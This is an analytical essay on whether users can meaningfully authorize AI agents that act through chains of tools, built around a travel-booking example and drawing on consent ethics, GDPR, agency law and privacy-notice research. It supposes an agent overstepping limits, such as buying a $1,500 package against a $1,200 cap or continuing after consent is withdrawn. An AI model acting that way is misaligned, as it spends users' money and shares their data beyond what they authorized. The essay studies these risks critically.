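# Can Users Meaningfully Authorize AI Agents That Act Through Long Chains of Tools?

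## AI agents, tool chains and permissions: the basics

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent can book a hotel, pay for it and put the dates in a calendar, whereas a chatbot can only recommend one. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals authorize an agent when they permit it to do something for them, within limits, much as they might authorize a broker. An agent often does only part of the job itself. One request can run through a series of tools, services and other agents, called a tool chain, and the user mostly sees the request and the result. It is an open question whether permission given at the start can count as meaningful authorization of everything in between.

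Travel is a convenient place to study AI agents that act through chains of tools, because such products already exist. Dent's *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (2026) reported in September that Booking.com has an agent called Lola that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Sandle's *AI agents now talk to travel systems* (2026) describes travel software as moving from suggesting destinations towards acting for people. On that account, competition could shift from apps to the less visible infrastructure that lets airlines, airports and loyalty schemes work together. *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025), the law firm Loeb's guide to Google's payment protocol for agents, gives the example of a user who asks for a flight and hotel within $700 and leaves the agent to deal with several merchants.

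The running example is a slightly larger version of that request. A user asks an assistant to book a three-day trip for at most $1,200. The assistant hands the job to another company's travel agent program. That program uses six services: a flight search, an airline, a hotel site, a payment processor, an insurer and the user's online calendar. Each service has five subcontractors, such as a cloud host, a fraud-screening firm or a company that sends confirmation emails. The assistant, the travel program, the six services and their 30 subcontractors make 38 parties in all. The numbers are invented, but the structure is not unusual.

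### How one request becomes many calls

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that another program runs when the model calls them. The most widely used standard for connecting models to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In July 2026 its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user talks to, clients are connectors inside the host, and servers are the services that offer tools.

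Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, describes the cycle. Suppose the travel program needs a flight. Its client requests a list of tools from the flight-search server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the expected inputs, such as a departure city and a date. The model receives these descriptions along with the user's request and writes a structured call that names a tool and supplies its input values. The client sends the call, the server runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. This repeats until the model judges the task finished.

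The specification's term for this design is "model-controlled". The user in the example did not need to name an airline, hotel or insurer. Nobody fixes the number of calls beforehand either. If a search for Friday finds nothing, the model searches for Saturday. If a server rejects a date because it has passed, it returns an error message, and the model corrects the date and tries again. Booking a room might take one call to open a basket, another to add the room and a third to pay, with the model carrying the basket's reference number from each call to the next. Servers may also add or remove tools over time.

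A tool chain gets harder to follow when one of the links is an agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for this case, and A2A Project's *What is A2A?* illustrates it with an international trip that one assistant splits among separate agents for flights, hotels, local tours, and currency and travel advice. Agents list what they can do in "Agent Cards" so that other agents can find them, but they need not expose their internal logic, memory or tools. The project gives sensible reasons for this opacity (it protects trade secrets and helps security), but it means the assistant could receive a finished itinerary with no record of which searches ran or which cheaper options the other agents rejected, and so be unable to show the user those steps if asked.

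Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about professional oversight in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which came out of a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. They write that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the important events happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask, and that another company may control the logs. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* calls the way one request branches into many steps "the fan-out". In an example from Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of Stormly, someone asks an agent why sales have dropped. The agent chooses an analysis, writes database queries and perhaps fetches outside market data, while the person who approved the question looks at none of these steps.

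### Where the user's permission enters

One way users can give an agent permission is through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where people approve or deny an app's access to their contacts or calendar. OAuth lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing their password.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes how an assistant gets permission to fetch a document from a company file store, and the calendar in the trip example works the same way. When the travel program first asks for access, the calendar refuses and directs it to an authorization server, the system that issues permissions for that calendar. The user logs in there and agrees. The authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the program attaches to every later request. Each time, the calendar checks that the token is valid,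 comes from an issuer the calendar trusts, is meant for this calendar, and has a scope that covers the request. The scope is the set of actions and data that a permission covers, such as adding events but not reading existing ones. If the program attempts something outside the scope, the calendar refuses and names the missing scope, which the program can then request.

This design is careful, but two of its properties seem poorly suited to a long chain. First, OAuth captures the user's agreement only once, when the user grants access. The agent may act on it "possibly hundreds of calls later", in Dissanayaka's words, and nothing in OAuth checks whether the user still wants what the agent is about to do. Second, the token goes no further than the first service. When the hotel site needs one of its own suppliers, MCP's rules forbid it to forward the token it received, so it must obtain a new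 credential in its own name. The rule is a good one because a company further down the chain could otherwise reuse the token elsewhere. But while the supplier can verify that the hotel site may call it, it has no way to verify that the traveller wanted the call. One proposed solution is delegation credentials, which are signed digital records of who authorized which agent to do what and until when. The payment protocol AP2 has a version that records the conditions under which an agent may buy something for a user.

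Authorization can also proceed without the user. In MCP's version of OAuth, the authorization server interacts with the user "if necessary" (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Dissanayaka notes that some flows have no human owner because the agent acts on its own behalf. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment seldom involves just a user and an application. It may include several clients, servers and authorization servers, along with the databases and internal services behind them.

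The host can also ask the user for approval before a tool runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lists as a principle that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and that users should understand what a tool does before authorizing it. The previous November's text, Model Context Protocol (2025), likewise called for users to understand and consent to all data access and operations. But MCP supplies very little machinery for this and, as the specification acknowledges, cannot enforce these principles, so approval is left to whoever builds the host.

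The consent principle is also weaker than it looks, because it uses "must" in lower case and the specification treats the word as binding only in capitals. The rules on tools say there SHOULD be human approval, but in standards language that word marks a recommendation, and the rules prescribe no particular way of interacting with the user. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) add in *Options, Not Clicks* that MCP defines no way to limit an approval to particular inputs or to revoke it later. An OAuth token does have a scope and an expiry date, which helps, but it governs access to an account and doesn't settle whether a particular call is a good idea.

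### What the user sees of the trip

In the example, the user therefore sees fairly little. The table covers the six services, assuming the assistant asks nothing along the way and shows a summary at the end.

| Service | What the user sees | What the user never sees | Undecided when the user says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight search | One flight in the itinerary | The fares the program rejected, and why | Departure times, stopovers |
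| Airline | A ticket and a confirmation email | Which subcontractors receive the passenger's details | Refundable or not, baggage |
| Hotel site | A hotel name and a price | How the site ranked its rooms | Location, cancellation terms, fees due at the desk |
| Payment processor | Charges on a card statement | Fraud checks and the firms that run them | One charge or several, whether the card stays on file |
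| Insurer | A policy document | The personal data behind the price | Whether to buy insurance at all |
| Calendar | A login screen and new entries | Which other entries the program read | Whether existing appointments may move |

The problem for authorization lies in the right-hand column. Better displays could, in principle, shrink the middle column, but they can't show the user what is still undecided at the time of approval. The program has not yet run its searches, so neither the assistant nor the user has the results.

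The spending limit still leaves the program with choices that matter to the user. Suppose a non-refundable flight costs $460, the same flight with a refund option costs $640, two hotel nights cost $540 and insurance costs $60. The non-refundable flight, hotel and insurance total $1,060. Switching to the refundable flight raises the total to $1,240, which exceeds the limit, but dropping the insurance brings it down to $1,180. At least two trips therefore satisfy the instruction exactly, and the user has authorized either of them, or arguably neither. The trips differ in how much money the user would get back after falling ill the week before.

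Even with the traveller's clear permission, a travel program may also need the airline's. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reported in November that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers.

### Authentication, authorization and consent

Authentication, authorization and consent are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes who is asking. Authorization can mean the user's act of giving permission, but in computing it also has a narrower sense: the check that the party asking may do a particular thing. Consent is a person's agreement to what someone else does to them or with what is theirs. It depends on what the person understood at the time, which a server cannot check.

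In the trip example, the travel program logs in to the insurer's system with genuine credentials, so authentication succeeds. Its account permits it to buy policies for customers, so the authorization check also succeeds. The insurer then passes the traveller's date of birth and travel dates to a subcontractor that calculates the price. Both logs are in order, but neither contains any evidence of whether the traveller agreed to the data being shared.

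In a business example from ITPro, an agent is allowed to read records in a customer database and to write to a marketing platform. If it copies customers' data from one to the other, each step is permitted but the combination is not, because no customer explicitly consented to this new use of their data. Sikkink also distinguishes authentication, which establishes that someone had access to a system, from what he calls attribution, which establishes that they asked the agent to take a particular action. He thinks the industry is furthest behind on attribution because it lacks a common way to carry the identity of the original request through the whole chain.

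### Three ways of handling permissions

Software makers currently have three methods for deciding whether an agent's next action goes ahead. With action-by-action approval, the agent pauses and shows a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one action. With standing rules, the user decides before the agent starts which types of action always run, which always require approval and which are never allowed. With automated review, a second model (the automated reviewer) allows or blocks actions in the user's place, as in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

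Products can combine permission rules with automated review. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that denies an action applies in every mode, and a rule that requires asking the user still triggers a prompt when the automated reviewer is active.

The host usually handles all three. In the trip example, the host is the user's assistant, which can raise a prompt, apply a rule or consult a reviewer before it hands the job to the travel program. After that, the calls come from another company's software, which has its own settings, and the user's choices don't directly control them. MCP does let a server stop in the middle of a call, return a request for confirmation and wait for the client to try again with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before its tools go ahead. The company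 that built the travel program decides whether it asks the traveller such a question, for instance about the refundable ticket.

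## What counts as informed authorization

Suppose the travel program buys the cheaper fare without asking about the refundable ticket, and the traveller falls ill the week before departure. Whether the traveller authorized that purchase depends on what authorization requires, and several fields answer that question differently. Medical ethicists ask what a patient must understand for consent to be valid. European data-protection law sets conditions for consent to the use of personal data. In agency law, which covers brokers, employees and others who act for someone else (the principal), authorization depends less on what the principal knew than on the limits the principal set.

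### Consent as autonomous authorization

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two ways people use "informed consent." One is autonomous authorization, an act by a particular person. The other is effective consent, meaning any consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old decides, after detailed discussions with doctors and friends, to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorized the operation, but her consent isn't effective. The opposite failure seems more likely with software, where someone who taps "Allow" to get rid of a window satisfies the procedure but may have authorized nothing.

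Faden and Beauchamp say a patient gives informed consent in the stronger sense when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from control by others. To authorize someone is to give them the right to act and to accept some responsibility for what they do with it. A patient who simply follows doctor's orders has assented, but she has not used any authority of her own. Faden and Beauchamp think that a person who doesn't understand that she is giving this right and accepting this responsibility has not given informed consent at all. By that standard, many people may never have given it. When a survey asked members of the American public what "informed consent" meant, one of the most popular answers was letting the doctor do whatever was necessary or best, and 21% said they had no understanding of it.

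However, the account requires neither disclosure nor approval of each act. A physician who needs an operation may already know everything relevant. A person can also authorize broadly, within general guidelines, and a patient could even autonomously leave every treatment decision to her physician. So a frequent flyer who knows that the cheapest fares are rarely refundable could authorize the travel program with one sentence, but the same sentence from someone who has never booked a flight might not count as informed authorization.

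Philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires actual understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a patient who receives a fair, simple explanation but fails to understand it through her own neglect. Some philosophers hold that her consent is valid because she had a proper opportunity to understand. But it seems that a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should at least try to explain it again. The disagreement matters a great deal for software, because if opportunity is enough, a clear screen would be too, even if nearly everyone skipped it. But a company can test how many people misunderstand its screens, and once it has, it is in the same position as the doctor who notices a patient's misunderstanding.

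The encyclopedia also lists three legal standards for which facts a doctor must explain: those doctors conventionally mention, those a reasonable patient would find relevant, or those this particular patient would find relevant. A reasonable traveller would probably want to know the cancellation terms. One with a bad knee would also want to know that the hotel has no lift, and an assistant that already knows about the knee should mention this.

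### The GDPR's definition

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent is not free if the person would suffer for refusing, and it is doubtful that consent is free if a company makes a service conditional on data the service doesn't need. Consent is specific if it is given for particular purposes. To be informed, the person must know at least which organisation is responsible for the data and what it wants the data for. Silence and pre-ticked boxes are too ambiguous to count as consent. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, although it does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

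The organisation must also be able to show that it has consent. *Consent, its modalities, dynamics and record-keeping* treats consent as a legal power to grant, refuse or end a permission, and argues that engineers can build systems that record each use of that power and act on it.

This test covers only personal data, so it can't determine whether the traveller agreed to buy a ticket. Some uses of personal data also don't require consent. An airline may process a passenger's name because it needs the name to perform the contract, and a subcontractor that only follows the airline's instructions doesn't need separate consent. Many of the 38 parties in the trip example could therefore handle the traveller's data lawfully even if the traveller never agreed to them by name.

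Where a company does rely on consent, lawyers disagree about how specific it must be. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022) reports an unresolved dispute over whether the GDPR permits broad consent, in which a person agrees once to a range of future uses. A consent procedure can also comply with the rules without informing anyone. A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2021) describes interviews with participants and staff of RUDY, an online research platform for rare diseases. It concludes that organisations often follow the letter of consent law rather than its spirit, and that researchers who want to inform participants need to build feedback into their studies. Consent that follows only the letter of the law is effective consent in Faden and Beauchamp's terms, but it may not be autonomous authorization.

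### How specific can consent be?

Requirements for medical consent grew stricter over several decades. *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) argues that this was a mistake, because consent can't be fully specific or explicit, and more specific consent isn't always ethically better.

In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill (2003) argues that people consent to an action under some description of it, and that their consent does not automatically extend to whatever follows from that description. After the scandal at Alder Hey, an English children's hospital that had kept dead children's organs, some parents objected that they had agreed to the removal of tissue but not of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right. Similarly, a traveller who agrees to a hotel near the station has not agreed to a room above a nightclub,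 even if the only hotel near the station is above one. Longer consent forms don't solve the problem, because there is always more detail to add and readers eventually can't cope with it.

Manson's *The Scope of Consent* makes this limitation look less alarming. Someone who lends a camera doesn't know what pictures the borrower will take, and a patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't know where the syringe was made. Manson calls consent "open-but-bounded". A request for five red apples leaves open which apples, but it excludes green ones. He also separates agreeing to something from permitting it. The patient permits a blood test with a Scottish syringe without having agreed to a Scottish syringe. Later regret doesn't necessarily undo a permission, even when the person would have refused had they known more. On this view, the traveller who fell ill probably permitted the non-refundable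 fare, since it was within the limits they had set.

Manson and O'Neill do not think these limits are the traveller's only protection. According to a review titled *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), they hold that consent waives particular obligations for a particular purpose. A patient who consents to surgery waives the surgeon's obligation not to cut her, but the surgeon's other duties remain. The standard of consent should depend on what the patient waives, so open-heart surgery needs a higher standard than taking a pulse. By analogy, a traveller who gives the travel program access to a calendar waives its duty not to look at the appointments, but the program still has a duty not to deceive the traveller or sell what it finds.

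This account is largely compatible with Faden and Beauchamp's. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* combines them, treating autonomous authorization as the act by which people waive their protections. They differ mainly on how much the person needs to know. The waiver view requires less knowledge because other duties protect the person. That is reasonable for surgeons, whose duties are well established, but less reassuring for a travel program. The review criticizes the book for having almost no case studies, and we would need some to establish which duties such a program still has after a user says yes.

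Critics of broad permissions think that consent without specifics isn't informed, however good the surrounding protections are. Hansson, in *Ethics and biobanks*, attributes this position to Caulfield and Árnason, and some cases support it. Researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, for research on diabetes. According to *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, the consent was designed to cover any "behavioral/medical" research, and the tribe later discovered that the samples had been used for other purposes. The limit set by the form was so wide that donors learned very little from it about what they were permitting.

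Hansson replies that information is adequate if it covers everything relevant to the person's choice, so a general description may be enough when many studies carry much the same risks and benefits. This is a good answer for people who care only about risk, but Wiertz and Boldt point out that self-determination also includes deciding which purposes to support. For example, a traveller might refuse on principle to fly with a certain airline, and they couldn't learn from a general statement about the safety of air travel whether the program was about to book a flight with that airline.

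*Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) offers a better reply. People often let others choose for them, for example by asking a friend to order at a restaurant. They can do this in an informed way, but they need different information than if they were choosing for themselves. They should want to know how the other person will choose, which values will count and what the choice is meant to achieve. If this is right, telling the traveller that the program favours hotels that pay it a commission would do more good than listing all 38 parties.

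This argument is harder to apply to agents because Sheehan and colleagues defend broad consent to research that has a governance process, in which researchers and oversight bodies decide which uses fit the original agreement. A traveller who delegates broadly to a commercial program has no such oversight.

### The agency-law model

A client who hires a human travel agent authorizes a goal and some limits, and the agent chooses the steps. People generally accept this arrangement even though the client doesn't approve every search. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, sets out the American rules for such arrangements. It summarizes case law and isn't a statute, but courts often rely on it. It defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent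 owes the principal loyalty, which rules out secret commissions, and must follow lawful instructions and pass on information that the principal would want.

An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. This authority includes whatever is necessary or incidental to the goal, so a travel agent with the $1,200 brief could pick an airline and reserve a seat without calling the client. But the belief has to be reasonable given everything the agent knows. If the client has mentioned an operation that might force her to cancel, the agent can't buy the non-refundable fare just because nobody prohibited it. A software scope is much cruder because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows about the client.

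An agent can also bind the principal without actual authority. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose a company introduces someone to a supplier as its buyer but privately tells her to spend no more than $10,000. If she orders goods for $12,000, the supplier can probably hold the company to the order. The buyer's own assurances alone would not have been enough, because the impression of authority has to come from the principal.

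A principal who approves an agent's unauthorized act afterwards ratifies it, which makes the act binding as if it had been authorized from the start. Conduct, such as keeping goods the agent bought, can count as approval. Ratification generally doesn't bind a principal who was unaware of important facts about the deal, and it covers the whole transaction or none of it.

A subagent is someone the agent appoints to do part of the job. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Subagency is the closest thing in the older law to a tool chain. The work can be delegated more than once, but at each step someone must be responsible for the next person's conduct.

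Agency law seems to suit AI agents better than medical consent does, because it assumes that the principal will not see most of the work. Its weakness, which medical ethicists would notice, is that it requires little evidence that the principal understood what they were delegating. For example, a client can be bound by a bad bargain because she gave an honest agent vague instructions.

### Who is bound by a $1,500 purchase?

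Suppose the travel program ignores the $1,200 limit and buys a package for $1,500. The analysis would be straightforward for a human travel agent, but a program can't be a legal agent because it isn't a legal person. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of their users, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

Legislatures dealt with a simpler version of this problem before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Under these statutes, a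 buyer or seller can't escape a contract merely because software made it, but they leave open whether a purchase above the user's limit is attributable to the user. The uniform act lets people undo certain errors, but only an individual's own mistakes in dealing with someone else's program, and here the traveller's side supplied the faulty program.

One way to fill the gap is to treat the program as the traveller's tool. A person who sets a machine to make purchases takes the risk that it will buy the wrong thing, so the seller can enforce the $1,500 contract. Singapore's Court of Appeal took a related approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known to decide whether a mistake could void the trades, and it upheld them. Looking at the programmer's knowledge made sense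 because those programs followed fixed rules, but it fits a language model poorly, since no programmer decided that the model should spend the extra $300.

Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, takes the other approach for European law, applying the rules of agency even though the software has no legal personality. Under this approach, a purchase that goes beyond the user's instructions generally can't be enforced against the user unless there was apparent authority. The user can then bring a claim against the tool's provider under contract law or, if there is damage, product liability law.

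Whether the traveller is bound depends largely on what the seller could see. Europe's new digital identity wallets are meant to carry attestations stating, for example, that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. If the seller received a similar record showing the $1,200 limit, it could hardly claim to have believed the agent was authorized to spend more, and the traveller should not be bound. An optional provision in the 2024 model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, reaches a similar result. Under it, a party can't rely on an automated action if that party should have known that the other side didn't expect the action.

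If the seller saw only a valid card and a linked account, its position is much stronger. The traveller would be bound outright under the tool theory, while under agency law the outcome would depend on whether linking the account made the program look authorized. In either case, the traveller might be able to recover the $300 from the company that ran the travel program or the one that supplied the assistant. The assistant's company would be responsible for the travel company's actions if the travel company was its subagent, which depends on whether the assistant's company ever agreed to act as an agent. A company that only licensed a tool may owe much less.

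The traveller can also ratify the purchase without meaning to, by reading the confirmation, seeing the price and taking the trip. They can't keep the flights and reject the insurance.

### Where long chains strain both models

The consent theories and agency law both assume that a person can set meaningful limits on someone else's later choices. Long chains make this harder, partly because so many of the choices come after the permission. A broad authorization can cover undecided steps, but the user has to realise what they have left open, which with software includes failed attempts. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries elsewhere. Even if the user prefers the second restaurant, the first already has the address. A human assistant would probably recognise that the failed attempt had still disclosed it. Permission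 to "make a reservation" doesn't specify how many restaurants may receive the address.

*From Chat to Agent* (2026) proposes limiting permissions to a single task, which should help with agents that keep their access after the task ends. It helps less when one task involves many parties. Consent normally permits a particular person or organization to act. In Manson's example, a woman who lets one visitor into her home has not let in another. The traveller has never heard of the fraud-screening firm, and may not even know that the assistant uses a separate travel program. Agency law can tolerate unknown subagents because the agent who appointed them remains responsible. In a chain of software companies, each with its own terms of service, it isn't obvious that anyone has accepted that responsibility. Jenkins and colleagues warn that consent without a clear scope could spread indefinitely,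 drawing people into dealings with parties they never meant to authorize. Withdrawing consent may also fail if an agent further along the chain keeps acting as if it still had permission.

Permissions can also be harmless separately and harmful together. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries, from which someone could work out when the home is empty. The trip creates the same risk. The hotel needs the dates of the stay and the payment processor needs a billing address, and a company that gets both knows where there is an empty house for three days. Neither disclosure looks objectionable. A human agent's duty of loyalty might cover the combination, because one person would hold both facts and owe the client some care with them. Once the facts are spread over several companies, each can truthfully say that it received only what it needed. (The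 theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from, was designed for problems of roughly this kind.)

Some of the people affected never gave permission, such as those whose names and appointments are in the traveller's calendar. O'Neill notes that medicine has always had this problem, since patients tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses without asking the relatives. She concludes from this that informed consent can't be required for all acceptable medical practice. It can't be required for all acceptable use of agents either, and the people in the calendar have to depend on duties that the traveller can't waive.

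### Four tests

Asking the user to approve every step would recreate the endless consent form that O'Neill warns about, even if it resolved some of these difficulties in theory. A more realistic standard takes from consent theories the requirement that the user understands and chooses, and from agency law the idea that the user chooses a goal with limits. This standard can be stated as four questions, to be applied more strictly as the stakes rise.

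1. Did the user understand the limits? They don't need to know the steps, which nobody can list in advance. They do need to know roughly what they have left open and how the agent will decide it. In the trip example, that means knowing that the program may buy a non-refundable fare and whether it earns commission on hotels.

2. Did the user choose the limits? Faden and Beauchamp's condition of freedom from control applies here. A default that a company selected and the user never noticed is the company's choice. So, arguably, is a sweeping permission that the user had to grant before the product would work at all.

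3. Does anyone enforce the limits down the chain? A $1,200 cap that only the assistant knows about gives the traveller a grievance after the $1,500 purchase but doesn't prevent it. The cap has to reach the parties that can exceed it, and somebody has to be responsible if they do.

4. Can the user find out what happened, and withdraw? O'Neill thinks that consent is genuine when people can get more information if they want it and can easily change their minds. She concedes that some things can't be undone, since a surgeon can't put an appendix back. A non-refundable ticket or an address already sent to a stranger is similar, so for actions like these the user needs the information, and the chance to say no, before the agent acts.

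## Written notices and why people stop reading them

Online services usually tell people what they are agreeing to in a written notice, such as a privacy policy or terms of service. A traveller who read these notices could find out what an airline or insurer does with their date of birth before deciding whether to agree. But very few people read them, for at least three reasons: reading takes too long, it seems futile when nobody can negotiate the terms, and companies design screens that steer people past the text. Shortening the notice fixes only the first of these problems.

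### What reading would cost

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The policies of 75 popular sites ran from 144 to 7,669 words, and a typical one had about 2,500, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. McDonald and Cranor used audience ratings to estimate that a person visits 1,462 different sites a year, so reading their policies would take 244 hours, with a range of 181 to 304. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its own inputs yield 244. That is 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Cranor, who studies these policies, told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that she spends less than 244 hours a year on them.

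Skimming saves less time than one might expect. McDonald and Cranor also asked 212 people to look up answers in a policy. Finding the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines, took about six minutes. Answering five simple questions, such as whether the site used cookies, took 23 to 24 minutes for policies of ordinary length. That is more than twice as long as reading one from start to finish, so people who spend ten minutes on a policy probably don't understand much of it.

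The annual figure is rough because nobody had good data on how many sites people visit in a year. It may be too high for people who worry only about card theft, since they could skip many policies. But it leaves out the time to compare policies across sites, which McDonald and Cranor think might double the total.

In the trip example, six services with five subcontractors each make 36 policies. At ten minutes each, the traveller needs six hours to read them for a three-day trip. The assistant's and the travel program's own policies add another 20 minutes. At McDonald and Cranor's 2008 values for people's time, six hours cost about $27 if the traveller reads in the evening and $215 if they read at work. If the program then switches to a hotel with its own five subcontractors, the traveller needs another hour to read the new policies. The traveller can't read the policies in advance, because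 the program hasn't chosen the services yet.

### What people do instead

In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The sign-up page offered a "quick join" button, and 74% used it to skip the privacy policy. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read at normal speed, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone had to look at the terms of service, which would have taken about a quarter of an hour to read, and the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

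The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of participants missed these clauses and 93% agreed to the terms. The few who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed. Reading may have changed their minds, or they may have read more because they were already wary.

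Students joining an imaginary website had little at stake, so the exact percentages may not apply to a $1,200 purchase. Their age doesn't seem to explain why they ignored the policies. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) had 500 people aged 50 and over go through a similar sign-up, and again describe people who express concern about privacy but ignore the policies.

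The NameDrop participants' attitudes suggest more than one reason why people skip the terms. Those who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read them, which fits the explanation that reading takes too much time and effort. But participants also saw the policies as a nuisance that kept them from getting to the service. Someone who feels that way might skip a two-minute notice as readily as a thirty-minute one.

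### When reading changes nothing

A user who objects to a clause can rarely do anything except leave. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) surveyed about 1,500 American adults and found that 58% wanted control over what marketers learn about them but had come to accept that they had little, which the paper calls resignation. Companies that treat a click on "I agree" as evidence of indifference are probably misreading many of their customers.

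Suppose the traveller does spend six hours on the 36 policies and dislikes the airline's fraud-screening firm. They can't ask the airline to use a different one, so they have to look for another airline, which may well use the same firm, or give up the trip.

Agents could help here because they can compare services quickly. A traveller could ask for a hotel that doesn't share guests' details with advertisers, and the travel program could search until it found one. But this only works if the hotels' policies are specific enough to compare and the program drops unsuitable hotels even when they pay a higher commission.

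### Banners that steer the choice

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to track the visitor. European law generally requires consent for this, so European sites show banners asking for it. Banners take seconds to read, so they are useful for studying effects of design that have little to do with length.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, varying the position, choices and wording of a cookie banner. Visitors were most likely to respond to a banner at the bottom left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when the choice was a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each type of cookie or each company separately. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes also had a large effect. The researchers estimate that if every box started empty, as the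 GDPR requires, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party tracking.

Many visitors never touch a banner, so the default determines whether a company counts them as accepting or refusing tracking. That number therefore doesn't show that 99.9% of people object to tracking, and a high acceptance rate under pre-ticked boxes is almost no evidence of consent.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (dark patterns are interfaces that push people towards the company's preferred choice). They gave 40 people a browser extension that showed different banners as they browsed. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed controls on the first page reduced it by 8 to 20 points. The sample is small, but such a large effect from moving one button is hard to dismiss.

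The company behind an assistant faces the same temptation. Its product works better, and probably earns more, when users grant wide access, so it has a reason to make "Connect everything" a large button and put the individual accounts behind a link. Jenkins and colleagues draw a further lesson from cookie banners, which is that asking for consent to every decision would make people used to the requests without informing them. (Researchers worry about consent becoming routine in health studies too.)

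### Why a summary helps only partly

Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that shortening long notices faces a "transparency paradox". A notice that people can read and understand has to leave out details that often matter, such as which companies receive the data and what they may do with it. Including them makes the notice too long and technical for most people to read.

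The sentence "We share your details with partners who help provide your trip" is true of all 30 subcontractors in the example, and anyone can understand it. But a reader could spot the empty-house problem only in a full list of what each recipient gets.

Very short signals can mislead people who rely on them instead of reading the policy. Some websites used to display a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies. McDonald and Cranor cite a study which found that sites with the seal typically had less protective policies than sites without it.

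Still, the paradox is less severe when a summary can be tailored to its reader, such as the traveller with a bad knee. For AI systems, *From Chat to Agent* proposes giving explanations when they become relevant and using "privacy guardians", AI tools that protect the user's privacy. A language model can read 36 policies in minutes and pick out the two sentences this traveller would care about. That would remove most of the work of reading, and I see no reason to think it is technically infeasible.

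 It would not give the traveller any new options, though, and the tool's maker would have to resist steering users itself.

### What people understand about account access

OAuth consent screens, where people approve an app's access to an account, name the app and list the permissions it requests, usually in a few lines. This makes them a fair test of whether brevity is enough.

Egelman (2013), in *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!*, studied people who could log in to websites with their Facebook accounts. He varied how trustworthy the site was, how much data it requested and how the consent screen looked. None of these changes had an observable effect, probably because participants didn't read the screens. However, 15% refused to log in this way because of privacy concerns, and 88% broadly understood what kind of data Facebook would hand over. They had seen such screens before and knew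 roughly what they contained, but they missed how one site's request differed from another's.

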